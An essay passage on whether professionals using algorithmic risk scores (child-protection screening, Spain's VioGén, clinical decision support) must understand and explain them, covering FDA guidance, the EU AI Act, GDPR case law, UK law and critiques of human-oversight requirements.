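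A designer can at least avoid making a display look like more evidence than it is. *Computer says 'don't know'* (Blackwell, Church and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype for reviewing video from officers' body-worn cameras. It plays the footage inside a bare outline of the surrounding buildings and leaves everything the camera missed empty, so investigators can see where they need to look for other evidence. It doesn't fill in where a person probably went after leaving the picture, although software could do this.

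## Whether accountability requires the professional to understand the model

One view is that whoever answers for a decision must be able to give its reasons to the patient, family, suspect or court, even if trials showed that explanations never improve decisions. If a mother asked a screener why she was being investigated, "the computer gave you a score of 17" would be a poor answer. She needs the reasons to correct a wrong record, or to argue that four reports from a hostile neighbour shouldn't count. On this view, she is entitled to them even if the decision was right, much as a defendant may hear the evidence even if he is guilty.

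The argument that accountability requires understanding the model is strongest when the score changed the decision. A screener who would have investigated anyway, because a toddler has a broken arm, can give that reason and leave the score out. But one Allegheny screener changed a recommendation because the score was high. If she can't say what the score added to the facts she already had, she can give only some of her reasons.

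Accountability doesn't require a screener to understand the whole calculation. In the Colorado trial, a score of 20 meant a 48% chance that the authorities would remove the child within two years. A screener could tell a mother that figure, what the score predicts and which records it uses, and a court could check all of it. The mother might reasonably object that the 48% describes other families. A list of the factors behind the score would make the answer more specific to her case.

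### Admitting a gap

Critics reply that a misleading reason is worse than none. In the invented model used earlier, a baby in a family with four earlier referrals has a risk of 50%, and the bar for the referrals is the longest. Suppose the screener tells the mother this, and she spends months getting one malicious referral struck from the record, which leaves three. The model treats three referrals the same as four, so the risk is still 50%. If the screener had admitted that she didn't know how the score would change, the mother could have asked the agency to rerun the model first.

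This is a good argument against careless explanations, but it doesn't show that professionals should give none. If a professional admits to being unable to explain part of a decision, that is acceptable only if somebody else can explain it.

Critics think the institution that chose and tested the model should answer for whether it works. A doctor answers for how she uses a blood test, and the laboratory answers for its accuracy. Likewise, a screener would answer for how she used the score, and the county for buying the model and checking that it works. This seems fair, since she didn't choose the model and can't retrain it. But the institution must actually have checked the model, and the BBC found that nobody had independently audited Spain's VioGén. Even when a model is well tested, the test results don't tell the mother why the county is investigating her.

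### The American exemption for clinical software

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the government regulates the software behind it. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from the kind of medical information found in a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must support a health professional rather than a patient. And it must let her "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

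The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current, non-binding guidance in January 2026. The guidance recommends telling the clinician in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, and how its makers developed and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected values.

A factor chart would supply only part of this. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, includes the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision isn't urgent. FDA would still regulate it, because the doctor can't tell three things:

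| What the doctor can't tell | Would a factor chart help? |
|---|---|
| Which information from the record the software considers | Partly, if it lists every factor |
| Whether the test cases were independent of the training cases and resembled her own patients | No |
| Which key variables influenced this recommendation | Yes, if it is faithful |

The 2026 revision didn't change the four conditions, which are set by statute, but it did change how FDA interprets them. FDA used to treat urgent decisions as a problem under the third condition and now treats them as a problem under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry doesn't have time for review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is the same, and that FDA still hasn't settled which decisions count as urgent.

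A more important change is that FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options, if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. At FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials confirmed that this can include software that gives a single risk score. The revision also advises makers to put the most useful information first and keep further detail available, much as Sibyl does.

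A score that predicts heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore be exempt from regulation. In the FDA's example, the same score is not exempt if it predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours. The guidance also classes sepsis alarms, alerts based on hourly readings and software that analyses X-rays as devices. Many of the hospital models in the trials and interviews above would not be exempt even if a chart explained them perfectly. Their makers have to satisfy the regulator instead, which is close to what people who prefer testing to explanation want.

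For software that qualifies, the exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will judge it for themselves. The evidence doesn't support this well, since the heat maps in the Michigan trial did little to protect clinicians from biased models. FDA says some makers may need to test whether clinicians can use their display, but officials had no specific recommendations when asked in March what such a test should look like. A company could claim the exemption for a chart that most doctors misread, and this might go unnoticed unless FDA asked for evidence.

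### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developer of a high-risk system and on the organisation that uses it. Under Article 13, the developer must make the system transparent enough for the organisation to interpret the output, and must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limits. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own over-reliance on it and override it. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

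The duty to understand the system therefore falls on its overseers, who may not be the frontline staff. A factor chart could be one of the interpretation tools that Article 14 mentions, but it wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show how often the model is wrong or for whom. The Act doesn't specifically require such a chart, so a developer might comply by providing clear error rates, good instructions and a simple output.

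Most of these duties have not started. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex gives these dates:

| Systems | When the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 start |
|---|---|
| Systems the Act lists by use, including many in policing and welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' systems already in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

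If VioGén counts as a high-risk AI system, Spain may have until 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the system's design after the rules take effect. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so organisations shouldn't plan on another delay.

The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied to every AI system. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "support the development" of that knowledge but needn't guarantee any particular level, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The stricter training duty for high-risk systems in Article 26 survives, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

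Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person seriously affected by a decision demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system must provide this even if a human made the decision, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. A factor chart alone can't satisfy Article 86 because it doesn't show what the officer did with the score, which somebody has to record at the time.

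The right covers only systems whose uses the Act lists. The list includes police tools for assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, such as VioGén, and tools for deciding on welfare benefits. It doesn't name the screening of child protection reports. Patients also have no such right when software is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, because the amendment didn't postpone it. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

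### The Court of Justice and the legal experts

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone. Where it allows them, the person affected can usually give her view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Lawyers disputed for years whether she could also demand an explanation, because the phrase "right to obtain an explanation" appears only in the law's preamble.

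In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

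The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. The company can work this out by rerunning the model with different values, but SHAP bars can't reliably show it for a complex model. A sentence such as "with one fewer unpaid bill, you would have passed" is therefore more likely to satisfy the court than a bar chart, if the company has checked it against the model.

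The ruling applies directly to few of the professionals in this field, because they make the final decision themselves. However, in 2023 the same court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient or family could try the same argument about a score that staff almost always follow. A separate EU directive covers police work on crime.

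For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations against the GDPR shortly before the 2025 ruling. Nine experts filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. Each expert played the in-house lawyer of a fictional bank whose model refused credit to anyone with too high a risk score. The explanations they judged were SHAP contributions, counterfactuals and rules.

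The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legality were mixed, and no method emerged as clearly compliant. They cared most about whether an explanation would help the customer exercise her rights, which is a higher standard than describing the calculation accurately. European data protection authorities had earlier advised companies to say which kinds of data they use, why those data are relevant and how they build a profile from them, and a bar chart leaves out most of this information.

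The study is small and concerns bank customers, so it can't show how a doctor or a judge would react to the same charts. It also assumed that the bank was truthful. State and colleagues point out that a bank and its customer may have different interests. If several counterfactuals are accurate, a bank could choose the one least likely to provoke a complaint.

### The United Kingdom

British law also distinguishes between decisions made with and without real human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions but kept safeguards for significant ones. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply when an official approves every score without reading it. The Act doesn't specify how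 much of the model that official must understand. A chart of the factors behind a score might help her take a meaningful part in the decision, but displaying it wouldn't prove that she did.

Public bodies have duties of their own. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The maker's wish to keep details secret did not excuse the force from this duty, and explaining individual matches to officers would not have met it.

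### Responsibility without the means to oversee

Many of these rules rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that staff keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that explanations haven't solved the problem. As a result, he argues, the policies make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When it causes harm, the blame can fall on the worker who was supposed to oversee it, rather than on the agency that bought it or the company that built it.

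If a woman graded medium risk by VioGén is killed, people could blame the officer for not raising the grade, though the officer couldn't know from the grade alone how often such women are attacked again. Allegheny staff could likewise override a flag, but some felt pressure not to.

Green's claim doesn't hold for Allegheny as a whole, because workers there overrode most of the tool's wrong recommendations. But they had each family's records and no explanation of the score. Requiring that overseers get more time and easy access to records might therefore help more than requiring a chart that explains the score.

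Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then to submit that justification for public review and democratic approval. A county that wanted to rely on factor charts would have to show that screeners catch more errors with them, and no study has yet shown this. Amsterdam came close to this kind of accountability when it tested Smart Check and then ended the pilot, and caseworkers didn't need to understand the model's curves for that. But a woman the model wrongly flagged would still have wanted to know why the city was investigating her, and she would have needed the officer who checked her file to tell her.
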